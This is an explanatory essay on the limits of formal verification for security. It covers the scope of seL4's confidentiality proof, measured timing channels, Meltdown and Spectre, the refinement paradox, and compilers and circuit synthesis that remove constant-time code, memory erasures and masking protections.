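Suppose the firewall is running and isn't allowed to send anything back to the driver. It holds a secret byte whose value is 167 in state s and 23 in state t. The condition requires the driver's memory, registers and kernel objects to be the same at the next tick in both cases. The firewall may have used the byte as an index into a table and loaded different cache lines, but the relation ∼ₚ doesn't compare caches, so this can't violate the condition.

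The theorem rules out storage channels in user memory, processor registers, interrupt masks and the kernel's own data. For example, the kernel reads the state of a communication endpoint when one partition sends a message to another. Murray and colleagues had to go through every possible endpoint state and show that the sender gets the same result each time.

The model represents time only as a series of timer ticks, which every partition may observe. Murray and colleagues knew that this leaves out timing channels, including those through shared caches and one in the scheduler. The kernel disables interrupts while it handles a system call, so a program that makes a call just before its time slice ends can delay the next partition. They considered it impossible to remove all such channels on ordinary modern hardware and recommended reducing their capacity according to the risk.

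### What had to change to make the theorem true

The kernel's code needed only one substantial change, a new scheduler. The original scheduler chose the highest-priority thread in the whole system, so one partition could affect when another ran. Murray and colleagues added one that gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed order and uses priorities only within a partition. The change took about two person-months.

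The specification took much more work, about 23 person-months. In some places it allowed several results that a program could tell apart, and the C code chose between them using internal data that the specification didn't mention. Such a choice could reveal a secret, so Murray and colleagues made the specification more detailed until it left no choice that a program could see. They then had to repair the functional correctness and integrity proofs. The confidentiality proof took another 26 person-months.

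The seL4 team handled other channels by restricting the system's configuration. seL4 deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability for it, so deleting a capability could reveal whether another partition held one for the same object. Nobody on the team had explicitly considered this channel before. The solution is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place no program can reach, so that no partition can delete the last one. The theorem also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal.

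### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The code that manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB, a cache for address translations) is correct, and these operations don't affect the kernel's behavior.
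- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct starting state.
- Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The developers proved the conditions for this, but they compiled the list of conditions by hand, and Isabelle doesn't check that it is complete.
- Devices that can access memory directly are absent or behave properly.
- The hardware model captures all relevant information channels. Only confidentiality depends on this assumption.

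Some of these have turned out to be false in particular versions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache management bug on 32-bit Arm that allowed a program with certain capabilities to crash the system. It affected every earlier version, including verified ones. The same release fixed a thread-switching fault that could let one thread overwrite another's value in the PAR_EL1 register. Murray and colleagues had described a similar possibility in 2013, in which someone moves the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgets to clear them. A later 2026 release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, for which the AI company Anthropic reported a number of issues.

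Developers can make that assumption true by fixing bugs like these, but the assumption about information channels is permanently false on ordinary processors, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges ("We know this not to be the case").

The confidentiality theorem is about a mathematical model whose states have no caches, so its proof is valid whether or not a real chip has them. For a physical machine, the theorem means only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels. Concluding that secrets don't leak at all would require the model to capture every channel, which it doesn't. Functional correctness and integrity don't have this requirement because they concern what the system does to its state, and an attacker who times memory accesses learns something without making a forbidden change.

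Heiser writes that the verification cannot rule out leaks through timing channels, but readers can easily miss this limit. The announcement for 64-bit Arm described a proof that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorization, and left the qualification to a link to the assumptions.

### How much information the timing channels carry

Cock, Ge and colleagues measured these channels on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014), collecting data for about 2,000 hours on six processors released between 2005 and 2012.

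Their main test was a covert channel through the cache. A sender and a receiver take turns on one core and share no memory. The sender evicts a chosen number of the receiver's cache lines. The receiver then accesses as many lines as it can before its time slice ends, and a helper thread counts them. If the sender has evicted more lines, the receiver waits for memory more often and accesses fewer lines. The receiver doesn't need a clock, because the kernel's scheduler interrupts it at regular intervals.

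Cock and colleagues recorded how often the receiver saw each count for each number of evicted lines. From these frequencies they calculated the channel's Shannon capacity, the most information that one observation can carry on average. Without countermeasures, the capacity was about 7 bits. Each observation took three one-millisecond slices, one for the sender and two for the receiver's threads, so the channel carried about 333 × 7 ≈ 2,300 bits per second.

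They tried two countermeasures. Instruction-based scheduling interrupts a program after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that the receiver always gets equally far. It works only if the receiver has no other clock. Cache coloring assigns memory so that the two programs never compete for the same part of the large cache, and the kernel flushes the small caches when it switches between them. The capacities, in bits per second, were:

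| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.MX 31 (Arm) | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (x86) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 (Arm) | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (Arm) | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| i.MX 6 (Arm) | 2011 | 2,100 | not measured | 12 |
| Exynos4412 (Arm) | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

The i.MX 6 is the chip for which the 32-bit Arm proofs are complete, from the security theorems down to the binary.

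The receiver keeps its count in its own memory, so the leak ends up in state that the model does describe. Murray and colleagues assumed that a program's behavior depends only on the registers and memory it can read. On a real processor, how far a program gets in a time slice also depends on what other programs have left in the cache.

Both countermeasures worked worst on the more complex processors. On the Exynos4412, the interrupt due after exactly 100,000 instructions arrived up to 120 cycles late, and the delay depended on how many cache misses the receiver suffered. With cache coloring, the two programs still competed for the TLB. Flushing the TLB reduced the channel's capacity only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues couldn't find the source of the remaining leakage. At that rate, a malicious program could in theory leak a 1,024-bit key in a little over 40 seconds.

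An attacker could exceed these figures. On the AM3358, cache coloring seemed to leave a capacity of only 5 bits per second, but this rose to 2,900 when the receiver also used the processor's cycle counter to time its own measuring loop. The sender in these tests was trying to leak as much as possible, though, and an unwitting victim would normally reveal less.

Cock and colleagues also attacked a server on seL4 over a network. The server ran a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose response time depended on the contents of encrypted packets. From an adjacent machine, the attacker could tell two packets apart almost every time from a single response. From Oregon, 12,000 kilometers from the server in Sydney, the attacker guessed right more than 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. OpenSSL's constant-time fix reduced the success rate from the adjacent machine to 62%.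 Having seL4 hold back each response until a set time reduced it to 57%, with less delay than OpenSSL's fix.

### Meltdown and Spectre on seL4

On December 25, 2017, nine days before Intel's statement about Meltdown and Spectre, a user asked on the seL4 mailing list about work to hide the Linux kernel's memory from programs, and doubted that seL4 was affected. Adrian, an seL4 developer, replied that seL4 doesn't randomize its kernel's location because it lacks the kinds of bug that randomization is meant to make harder to exploit, so it had nothing to fix there. But Adrian agreed that programs could probe the microarchitecture to find out what other programs were doing, and said there was currently no practical way to prevent this.

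Meltdown made it necessary to hide the kernel's memory from user programs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (April 11, 2018) introduced a form of kernel page-table isolation for 64-bit x86, which users can turn off on hardware that isn't vulnerable. The release also protected the kernel against Spectre on x86 by default. This didn't stop programs from using Spectre against each other, so the release offered options to clear branch predictions and predicted return addresses whenever the kernel switches between programs.

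Neither attack makes seL4 violate its specification. In a Meltdown attack, the kernel handles the processor's exception exactly as specified. The cache management bug in the 2026 release did make the kernel violate its specification, because a specified operation ended in a crash. Verifying the cache management code against an accurate hardware model could have exposed that bug. Verifying more code would not have exposed Meltdown if the hardware model left out caches and timing.

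The specification can also omit details about things its language can express. Klein and colleagues could find the two holes in access control by comparing the specification with a security property, because both holes concerned capabilities and state changes. To prove anything about timing leaks, the developers would have to add time or microarchitectural state to the model. In his July 2018 slides, *Stop the Leaks!*, Heiser marked the existing security proofs "SPATIAL ISOLATION ONLY!" According to a summary on the website of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, a 2018 paper by Ge, Yarom and Heiser found that processors lacked the mechanisms an operating system needs to close the timing channels that Spectre uses. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks was still in progress in 2026 and relies on processors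 that provide those mechanisms.

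## Why a proof of correct behavior does not establish secrecy

Refinement always preserves properties of single runs, such as integrity, but it can break confidentiality, which depends on how runs with different secrets compare. The seL4 developers therefore had to remove nondeterministic choices from their specification before refinement would carry confidentiality over to the C code. Even when refinement preserves confidentiality, it rules out leaks only through what the specification treats as observable.

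### Properties of runs and properties of systems

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system as the set T of its possible traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces. The system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so a verifier can judge each trace separately. For example, a rule might forbid a program from writing to the network after reading a file, and a single trace in which it does so is enough to show a violation.

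Noninterference can't be judged from a single run. If a program outputs 1, you can't tell whether the output depends on a secret without knowing what the program could have output if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set H of acceptable systems, and a system T satisfies it if T ∈ H. All the secrecy policies they investigated were hyperproperties and not trace properties. The same is true of some policies unrelated to secrets, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

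Verifiers can still prove many hyperproperties. If two runs are always enough to show that a hyperproperty is violated, a verifier can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and prove a trace property of the pair. The seL4 proof similarly compares two states, s and t.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose a system holds a secret bit and outputs one bit. The specification allows either output, whatever the secret is. An implementation that outputs the secret satisfies this specification, so proving it correct does not establish secrecy.

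| Secret | Output | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allowed | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Allowed | Never happens |
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Never happens |
| 1 | 1 | Allowed | Possible |

Both of the implementation's runs are among the four that the specification allows, so the implementation refines the specification. A system keeps the bit secret only if its possible outputs are the same for both values of the bit. The specification meets this condition because it allows outputs 0 and 1 for either value. The implementation violates it by producing a different output for each value, so anyone who sees the output learns the bit.

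An implementation that always outputs 0, or always outputs 1, would also refine the specification, and it would reveal nothing. A proof of refinement doesn't distinguish it from an implementation that outputs the opposite of the secret, which refines the specification too but leaks the bit completely.

In general, an implementation's traces T′ are a subset of the specification's traces T. If T ⊆ P, then T′ ⊆ P, so refinement preserves every trace property. But T ∈ H does not imply T′ ∈ H. In the example, the specification allows a run with secret 1 and output 0, so an observer who sees a 0 can't rule out that the secret is 1. The implementation removes that run, so an observer who sees a 0 can conclude that the secret isn't 1.

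Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a general rule for which conditions survive refinement. A condition survives if it only requires that all combinations of runs be acceptable, because removing runs leaves fewer combinations to check. Refinement can break a condition that requires certain runs to be matched by some further run, since it may remove that further run.

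Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) gives a simple example. If a specification allows a secret to have either of two values, ordinary refinement permits an implementation in which it can have only one, so the value is no longer secret.

One response is that the specification was never secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* cites Roscoe, who thought it would take a good deal of sophistry to argue that a process is secure when it may behave insecurely. People who agree can demand observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an observer at the start continue to look the same. The specification above fails this test because its output can differ when nothing else does. This stricter condition is preserved by refinement, since the condition concerns all pairs of runs and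 doesn't require any further run to exist. However, it also rules out harmless variation, such as unpredictable scheduling choices that don't depend on secrets.

Morgan instead keeps such specifications and changes the definition of refinement. The shadow of a run is the set of secrets that an attacker must still consider possible when the run ends. Whenever the implementation can produce an output, secret and shadow, the specification must be able to produce the same output and secret with a shadow that is a subset of the implementation's. In the example, the specification's shadow is {0, 1} after either output, while the implementation's shadow after a 0 is {0}. Since {0, 1} is not a subset of {0}, the implementation is not a secure refinement.

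The paradox arises because "output 0 or 1" can mean either that the implementer may choose which value to output or that an observer must not be able to infer anything from the output. Ordinary refinement accounts for only the first meaning.

### A processor whose interrupts reveal a secret

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes how the same problem can occur in a processor. An interrupt is a signal, for example from a network card, that makes the processor pause a program and run other code, called a handler. An ISA may require the processor to pause between two instructions, but it often doesn't specify which two. In the paper's example, a processor takes an interrupt immediately if and only if a secret bit is set.

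Suppose an interrupt arrives when the processor is about to execute the instruction at address 100. If the secret bit is 1, the processor takes the interrupt there. If the bit is 0, it executes that instruction first and takes the interrupt at address 104. The processor saves the address of the program's next instruction so that the program can resume later. The interrupt handler can read this address and determine the bit from it. The leak is in a value that the ISA describes, so the handler doesn't need a clock to detect it.

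The ISA permits either stopping point, so both runs comply with it. To prove refinement, a verifier only has to find, for each run, a permitted choice that matches it, even if the processor used a secret to make that choice.

Lau and colleagues require that the choice of where a processor stops depend only on public information. Requiring every processor to stop at the same point would also prevent the leak, but it would rule out many secure designs.

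### Finalisation and unintended observations

A specification that leaves no choices open avoids the refinement paradox, but refinement then preserves secrecy only for the observations that the specification includes. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) makes this limit explicit for compilers. A compiler that preserves a program's traces exactly also preserves noninterference for the inputs and outputs in those traces, but this does not protect against an attacker who observes something else.

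A similar limit applies when an implementation has variables that the specification lacks. Lamport and Schneider show how to translate a secrecy condition between the two, but warn that the translation may not be useful, because the public and secret values might together determine everything in the specification but not everything in the implementation.

Clark, Stepney and Chivers analyze this problem in *Breaking the Model* (2005) through finalisation, a step in refinement proofs. A specification and its implementation often represent data differently, so a proof has to translate both into common terms before comparing them. Finalisation is this translation at the end of a run. It determines what counts as observable, because anything the translation drops is left out of the comparison.

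Their example is a specification that outputs a set, which has no order, and an implementation that outputs a sequence. Finalisation discards the order, so the proof succeeds. For example, a service might be supposed to reveal which users are online. If three are, the specified output is the set {Ann, Bo, Cy}. The implementation sends the names in the order in which the users logged in, such as Cy, Ann, Bo. Someone who reads the raw message learns who logged in first, which the service may have been meant to hide. Three names can appear in six orders, so the order can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of extra information.

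Clark and colleagues compare finalisation to a pair of glasses that the observer is supposed to view the output through. An attacker can take the glasses off and look at the raw sequence, or measure something that isn't part of the output, such as timing or power consumption. Clark and colleagues call these unwanted finalisations. The service could shuffle the names before sending them, but its designers would then have to check how shuffling affects the timing. Even the intended finalisation can leak information. If a directory listing filters out classified files, the time it takes may depend on how many there are.

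An attack on the TENEX operating system shows how much an unintended observation can reveal. TENEX checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one. Users were meant to learn only whether the whole password was correct. But an attacker could place a guess in memory with its first character at the end of one page and the rest on the next. If the first character was right, TENEX tried to read the next page and caused a page fault, which the attacker could detect. By shifting the guess across the page boundary one character at a time, the attacker could find each character in turn. A password of six lowercase letters takes at most 6 × 26 = 156 guesses this way, compared with up to 26⁶, or about 309 million, without the page faults.

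A secret can leak this way even when the specification leaves no choices open. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a deterministic mathematical model. Each architectural state corresponds to many microarchitectural states, since the cache can differ while the registers and memory stay the same. A program can take a secret bit as input, use it to change the cache, and then erase it from the registers and memory. The program ends in the same architectural state for both values of the bit, but in different microarchitectural states. A second program whose speed depends on the cache can then recover the bit with a timer.

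Making the timer less precise doesn't restore the intended view. Mcilroy and colleagues give the example of a load that takes 3 cycles from the fastest cache and 12 from the next one. On a 3 GHz processor, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, far less than the 1,000-nanosecond resolution of many software clocks. But an attacker can repeat the measurement in a loop, and after about 330 repetitions the differences add up to roughly one clock tick.

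### Three ways a specification can be silent

A specification can fail to constrain a leak for several reasons:

- It leaves a choice open. Its language can describe the alternatives, but the specification permits more than one of them.
- Its language lacks the quantity. Such a quantity is an unmodeled dimension, meaning that it varies in the real system but has no counterpart in the specification's language.
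- The specification, or a proof about it, assumes that something has no effect on the behavior it describes.

The same effect can belong in more than one place, depending on how one measures it and which specification one uses:

| Effect | Specification or model | Kind of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at which the processor takes an interrupt | ISA | Leaves a choice open |
| Clock cycle in which the processor takes an interrupt | ISA | Lacks the quantity |
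| Extra time for a load that misses the cache | ISA | Lacks the quantity |
| Power use | ISA | Lacks the quantity |
| Cache management by the kernel | seL4's functional proof | Assumes no effect |
| Disturbance of one memory cell by accesses to others | Usual models of memory | Assumes no effect |

A choice that the specification leaves open is the easiest to deal with, because the specification already has the terms needed to restrict it. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) discusses how Arm's manual restricts such choices. The manual describes the results of some instructions as "UNKNOWN", which lets them vary from chip to chip and from moment to moment. But it forbids an UNKNOWN value from revealing information that software at the current privilege level, or a lower one, could not otherwise obtain.

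A model can turn such a choice into a false assumption. Murray and van Oorschot point to a formal model of Arm's architecture that represents every UNKNOWN value by the same constant. The model lets one prove that an instruction always produces the same UNKNOWN value, which is false for real chips. They thought this was unlikely to undermine the isolation proofs that researchers had done with the model, because the manual already limits what these values may reveal.

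If a specification language can't describe a quantity such as power use, nobody can restrict that quantity without extending the language, and each extension covers only what it adds. Lau and colleagues' specification includes timing down to the clock cycle, but excludes power use and timing within a cycle. Hiding one quantity can also change another. McIlroy and colleagues note that a processor that waits to hide how quickly it finished may use less power while waiting.

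A hardware model can omit processor state as well as physical effects like time or power. Murray and van Oorschot recount a leak in seL4 that involved the exclusive monitor, processor state that programs use to coordinate access to memory. A load instruction sets the monitor, and a matching store succeeds only if nothing has cleared it since. The kernel never used this state, so the hardware model in its proof left it out, and the kernel didn't clear it when switching between threads. One thread could conceivably have used it to signal to another. Anna Lyons found the problem in 2012, within a month of Murray and colleagues' written warning that their theorem could miss such a channel. The ISA already described the monitor, so the team could look for similar omissions by proving a confidentiality property of a fuller ISA model.

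False assumptions can be more damaging, because they can make the system violate its functional specification. The cache management bug that let a program crash 32-bit Arm systems broke one of the seL4 Foundation's listed assumptions. Rowhammer attacks break another. They access some rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change, whereas in most models a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attacks can change data that the kernel is supposed to protect. By contrast, a cache timing attack or a secret-dependent interrupt leaves every specified result correct.

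### Do side channels refute formal verification?

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked at Google on Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, concluded from Spectre that speculative attacks on the hardware of the time defeated all confidentiality that a programming language enforces. They argued that proving a processor architecturally correct would not help, and that the attacks called proofs about the safety of programming languages into question. "Our models, our *mental* models, are wrong," they wrote. Kocher and colleagues listed static analysis, which checks programs without running them, among the security methods whose assumptions speculative execution violates.

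Murray and van Oorschot distinguish a proof, which is a deduction about a formal model, from a claim that a deployed system is secure, which is about the physical world. They consider code with a bounds check like the one in the first Spectre variant. In a suitable model, one could prove that this code affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. On a processor vulnerable to Spectre, the code can affect other parts. The claim about the processor is therefore false, but the deduction about the model remains valid.

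An attack can't refute a sound proof, but a theorem doesn't establish its conclusion for a machine that violates one of its conditions. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't establish confidentiality on a machine whose caches violate its conditions. For Murray and van Oorschot, one benefit of a proof is that it concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions, so a security evaluator can examine those and ignore large parts of the code.

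This benefit depends on people knowing what the assumptions are, and many don't. In February 2018, a Google search returned more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" and "zero bugs". Experts also find the theorems hard to interpret. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

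McIlroy and colleagues added branch prediction to their model and sketched a proof that a certain defense works in it. In this defense, the program keeps a register at 1 while the processor is on the correct path and sets it to 0 if the processor has taken a wrong branch. The program multiplies the address of every load by this register, so loads on a wrong path go to address 0, where there is no secret. But the proof covers only mispredicted branches. In another type of Spectre attack, the processor executes a load before an earlier store to the same address has finished, so the load receives an outdated value. The team found no effective software defense against this attack, and Chrome switched to running different sites in separate processes.

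Their experience is a good reason not to treat a proof as a guarantee about everything an attacker can observe. Proof was still useful as a method, since extending the model let them reason about an attack that the old model could not represent.

### What a proof implies about a property the specification omits

Suppose each run of a system has a part x that the specification describes and a part y that it doesn't mention. If the system satisfies the specification, it still does when y is changed in every run to any other value, even one calculated from a secret, because x stays the same. A proof that the system satisfies the specification therefore doesn't rule out any value of y.

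The designer of the toy division unit could make every division take one cycle more than the value of the divisor, treated as an unsigned number. With a 32-bit divisor, a division would take up to 4,294,967,296 cycles, or about 1.4 seconds at 3 GHz. The unit would comply with the ISA, but anyone who counted the cycles could work out the whole divisor.

Someone who inspects the circuit can tell this design from one that takes 32 cycles for every division, but a programmer who has only the ISA cannot. Reineke points out that a future processor can also introduce a new source of leakage that makes existing programs insecure, without breaking any guarantee in the ISA.

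Designers mostly choose the timing to make programs run faster, which tends to produce leaks. Caches, branch predictors and early exits from a division all save time by exploiting something about the data or about earlier activity. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that attackers can observe nearly every such optimization. A useful optimization has to keep saving time however long a program runs, so an attacker can trigger it repeatedly until the total difference is large enough to measure. If it stopped after a fixed number of uses, the attacker might not be able to detect it, but its benefit would approach zero as the program ran longer.

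## How compilers and circuit synthesis remove protections the specification does not mention

A processor designer who shortens some divisions gains speed by changing timing that the specification leaves open. An optimizing compiler makes similar trades automatically when it translates source code into machine instructions. It looks for a translation that runs fast or takes little space, among those that produce the results the language's specification prescribes. This makes it an optimizing solver, which is any search process that looks for a solution scoring well on a stated criterion. The compiler's criterion does not include secrecy, so if a programmer adds instructions that protect a secret without affecting the results, removing them saves time and improves the score.

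Simon, Chisnall and Anderson, in *What you get is what you C* (2018), point out that the C standard covers only effects visible in an abstract machine, so programmers can't state in C that code must take constant time. Programmers instead rely on code patterns that happen to compile into safe instructions, and a new compiler version can break these patterns without warning.

### Branch-free code that turns back into a branch

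Kyber is an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which the US standards institute NIST adopted as ML-KEM. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into the number 0 or 1665. A branch on the bit could reveal it through timing, so the reference code uses a mask instead:

```
mask   = -bit           // all zeros if bit is 0, all ones if bit is 1
result = mask & 1665    // 0 or 1665
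```

The machine code that the Clang compiler produces at a low optimization level, reproduced in *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, amounts to this:

```
result = 0
if bit is 0, skip the next line
result = 1665
```

Both versions give the same result for either value of the bit. In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, Purnal (2024) reported that Clang versions 15 to 18 could introduce this branch. A crude attack run on Purnal's laptop recovered an ML-KEM 512 key in under ten minutes. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-36405* (2024), the attack needed only the total time of each decapsulation, the operation that uses the secret key.

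Clang is part of LLVM, a compiler framework that rewrites a program in a series of passes. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, worked out which passes cause such leaks. In a case like Kyber's, the branch appears in three steps:

1. A pass that simplifies arithmetic replaces the mask with a `select` instruction, which takes one of two values depending on a condition. `select` belongs to LLVM's internal language, and nothing leaks yet.
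2. The part of LLVM that generates x86-64 code turns `select` into a conditional move, a machine instruction that does the same thing without a jump. The code is still safe.
3. A later pass estimates whether a jump would be faster than the conditional move. If so, it substitutes the jump, and the code now leaks.

Three compiler passes could each break the same piece of RSA code in the encryption library BearSSL. The code looks up a secret position in a table by reading every entry and masking out all but one. An outer loop goes through the entries, and an inner loop applies the same mask to each word of an entry. One pass moves unchanging conditions out of inner loops, so the compiled program skipped the inner loop for every entry except the secret one. When Geimer and Maurice turned that pass off, vectorization, which processes several words at once, introduced a branch instead. With both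 off, the pass that converts conditional moves introduced one. The program was constant-time only when all three were off.

Vectorization can expose some programs to leaks, but in Kyber it has the opposite effect. The cryptography company PQShield lists the leak at Clang's higher optimization levels when the user turns vectorization off.

Newer compilers tend to remove more protections because their passes recognize more patterns. The BearSSL leaks occur with LLVM 18 but not with LLVM 12. Simon and colleagues saw a similar trend in much older versions. They wrote four branch-free versions of a function that returns one of two numbers, and compiled each for 32-bit x86 at three optimization levels, both on its own and as part of a calling function. Clang 3.0 introduced a branch in 7 of the 24 combinations, and Clang 3.3 and 3.9 did so in 14. One version stayed branch-free in every combination,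 but another that did the same arithmetic in a single function instead of several did not. Geimer and Maurice found no such branches in these functions on 64-bit x86, where compilers can use conditional moves.

### How often compilers introduce these leaks

In *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues report the largest count of leaks introduced by compilers. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using GCC versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18 at up to seven optimization levels. They ran the programs in an emulator with different keys and compared which instructions ran and which memory addresses the programs accessed. They filtered out leaks that were already in the source code, to isolate those the compiler added.

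Compilers introduced at least one secret-dependent branch in 429 (7.5%) of the 5,716 binaries (compiled programs) and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%). The tested combinations include old compilers and less common processors, so these rates do not apply to the software people typically run. MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 had the worst results. The method can miss leaks, and some of the leaks it finds may be useless to an attacker.

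Five of the eight compiled libraries had side-channel leaks, including HACL\*, whose source code had been formally proven to have none. One HACL\* function uses a mask to choose between two numbers. For 32-bit Arm processors, LLVM 15 replaced the mask with code that selects the address of one number and reads only that number, so the cache can reveal the choice.

Some of these changes didn't make the program faster, because the compiler relies on an estimate of speed that can be wrong. When compiling the Botan library for RISC-V, LLVM 15 added a branch that skips an exclusive-or instruction when it would have no effect. Schneider and colleagues expected the branch to be slower than the instruction it skips.

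Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, report higher figures. They tested six compilers and found violations in 93 of 127 algorithms and in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases, or 14%. But they included leaks already in the source code, such as lookup tables in AES, so their figures overstate how many leaks compilers add. They also found that some leaky source code compiled into programs without the leak.

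### An erased password that stays in memory

Careful programs overwrite a password or key after using it, so that an attacker who later gains access to the memory finds nothing there. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, give an example that looks roughly like this:

```
password = malloc(SIZE)        // reserve memory
... read and check password ...
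memset(password, 0, SIZE)      // overwrite it with zeros
free(password)                 // release the memory
```

A program that checks passwords may overwrite each one with zeros after use so that it does not stay in memory. Because the program never reads the zeros, this write is a dead store, and compilers routinely delete dead stores to save time. The C standard permits this because the contents of memory that a program can no longer reach are not part of the program's meaning. The compiled program checks passwords as before, but leaves each one in memory.

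Yang and colleagues examined eleven security projects with a modified version of Clang 3.9 that reported the writes it deleted. The compiler removed 51 erasures in seven of the projects, and 32 of those involved data that the researchers considered sensitive. Every project had its own erasing function. Four of these functions could fail in at least one configuration, and four other projects had effective functions but didn't use them everywhere. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL consistently used an effective one.

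An attacker needs a second flaw to read a password left in memory. OpenSSH had both flaws before the 2017 study. In January 2016, its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious server read private keys from memory. The keys were readable partly because earlier erasures had failed.

Programmers have tried to hide the purpose of the erasure from the compiler. OpenSSL called the erasing function through a pointer marked `volatile`, meaning its value may change at any time, so the compiler can't assume that the call only writes zeros. This worked with every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. A compiler must read the pointer, but it could then check whether it points to the ordinary `memset` function and, if so, delete the write.

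Even a successful erasure may leave parts of a secret in memory. Simon and colleagues found that compilers copy parts of secrets to temporary memory locations that have no name in the source code, so the programmer can't erase these copies. The researchers added an option to Clang that clears these locations and the registers when a function returns.

One might hope to check the compiler's output afterwards. Deng and Namjoshi (2018), in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, proved that for dead stores this is easy for correctness and impossible in general for secrecy. To check correctness, a tool only has to confirm that each deleted write was dead and that nothing else changed, which takes polynomial time. For secrecy, they consider a program that runs some arbitrary code Y and then handles a secret h:

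| Original program | After dead store elimination |
|---|---|
| run Y | run Y |
| x := h | x := h |
| x := 0 | |

If Y finishes, the second program ends with the secret in x and the first does not, so the deletion introduced a leak. If Y runs forever, neither program reaches the secret. A tool that could always determine whether the deletion was safe could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

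Deng and Namjoshi instead designed a compiler pass that deletes a dead store only if it can establish that the deletion adds no leak, so it sometimes keeps stores it could safely have deleted. They also showed that another standard transformation, static single assignment, is inherently insecure. It gives every assignment its own variable, so `x = 0` may clear a new location and leave the password in the old one.

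### Masked circuits that reveal what they mask

Logic synthesis turns a description of a circuit into a network of gates. A synthesis tool may choose any network that computes the specified outputs, and it looks for one that is small, fast or low-power.

The power a gate uses depends on the values on its wires, so someone who measures a chip's power use can learn about its secrets. Masking defends against this by splitting each secret bit into two shares. To hide a bit a, the circuit generates a random bit a₁ and computes a₀ = a ⊕ a₁, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. Either share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever a is.

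Suppose the circuit has to compute a AND b, written ab, from the shares of a and b. It can use another random bit r and produce these two shares of the result:

c₀ = r

c₁ = (((r ⊕ a₀b₀) ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ a₁b₀) ⊕ a₁b₁

Combining c₀ and c₁ gives ab, because r cancels out and the four products sum to (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁). Each product, such as a₀b₁, is 1 a quarter of the time, whatever a and b are. Because r is added first, every intermediate sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once the signals have settled, no single wire reveals anything about the secrets.

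This takes four AND gates and four XOR gates. By the rules of Boolean algebra, a smaller circuit computes the same c₁:

c₁ = r ⊕ (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁)

The optimized circuit needs only one AND gate and three XOR gates, and its outputs match the original's for all 32 combinations of the five input bits. But one of its wires carries a₀ ⊕ a₁, which equals the secret a, and another carries the secret b. Although the outputs still look masked, the power used by the internal gates depends directly on these secrets.

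Whether a tool makes this simplification depends on its algorithms and settings. Designers can mark gates or blocks that the tool must leave alone, but they must know which ones to mark.

Synthesis tools can also remove redundant checks. A chip might compute a result twice and raise an alarm if the two copies differ, which could mean that an attacker has disturbed one of them with a laser. The copies never differ in the tool's model of the circuit, so the tool can merge them and replace the alarm signal with a constant 0. Simon and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where a program reads a variable several times to detect tampering and the compiler removes the repeated reads. They warn that compilers may also delete noise that programmers add to hide timing or power use.

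### Telling the compiler what to preserve

The most direct remedy is to include the protection in the instructions given to the compiler. Simon and colleagues added a built-in function to Clang that chooses between two values. On 64-bit x86, it compiles to a conditional move after the passes that could have turned it into a branch. LLVM's maintainers never adopted the function, though code using it ran less than 1% slower than OpenSSL's handwritten equivalent in one test and about 4% faster in another.

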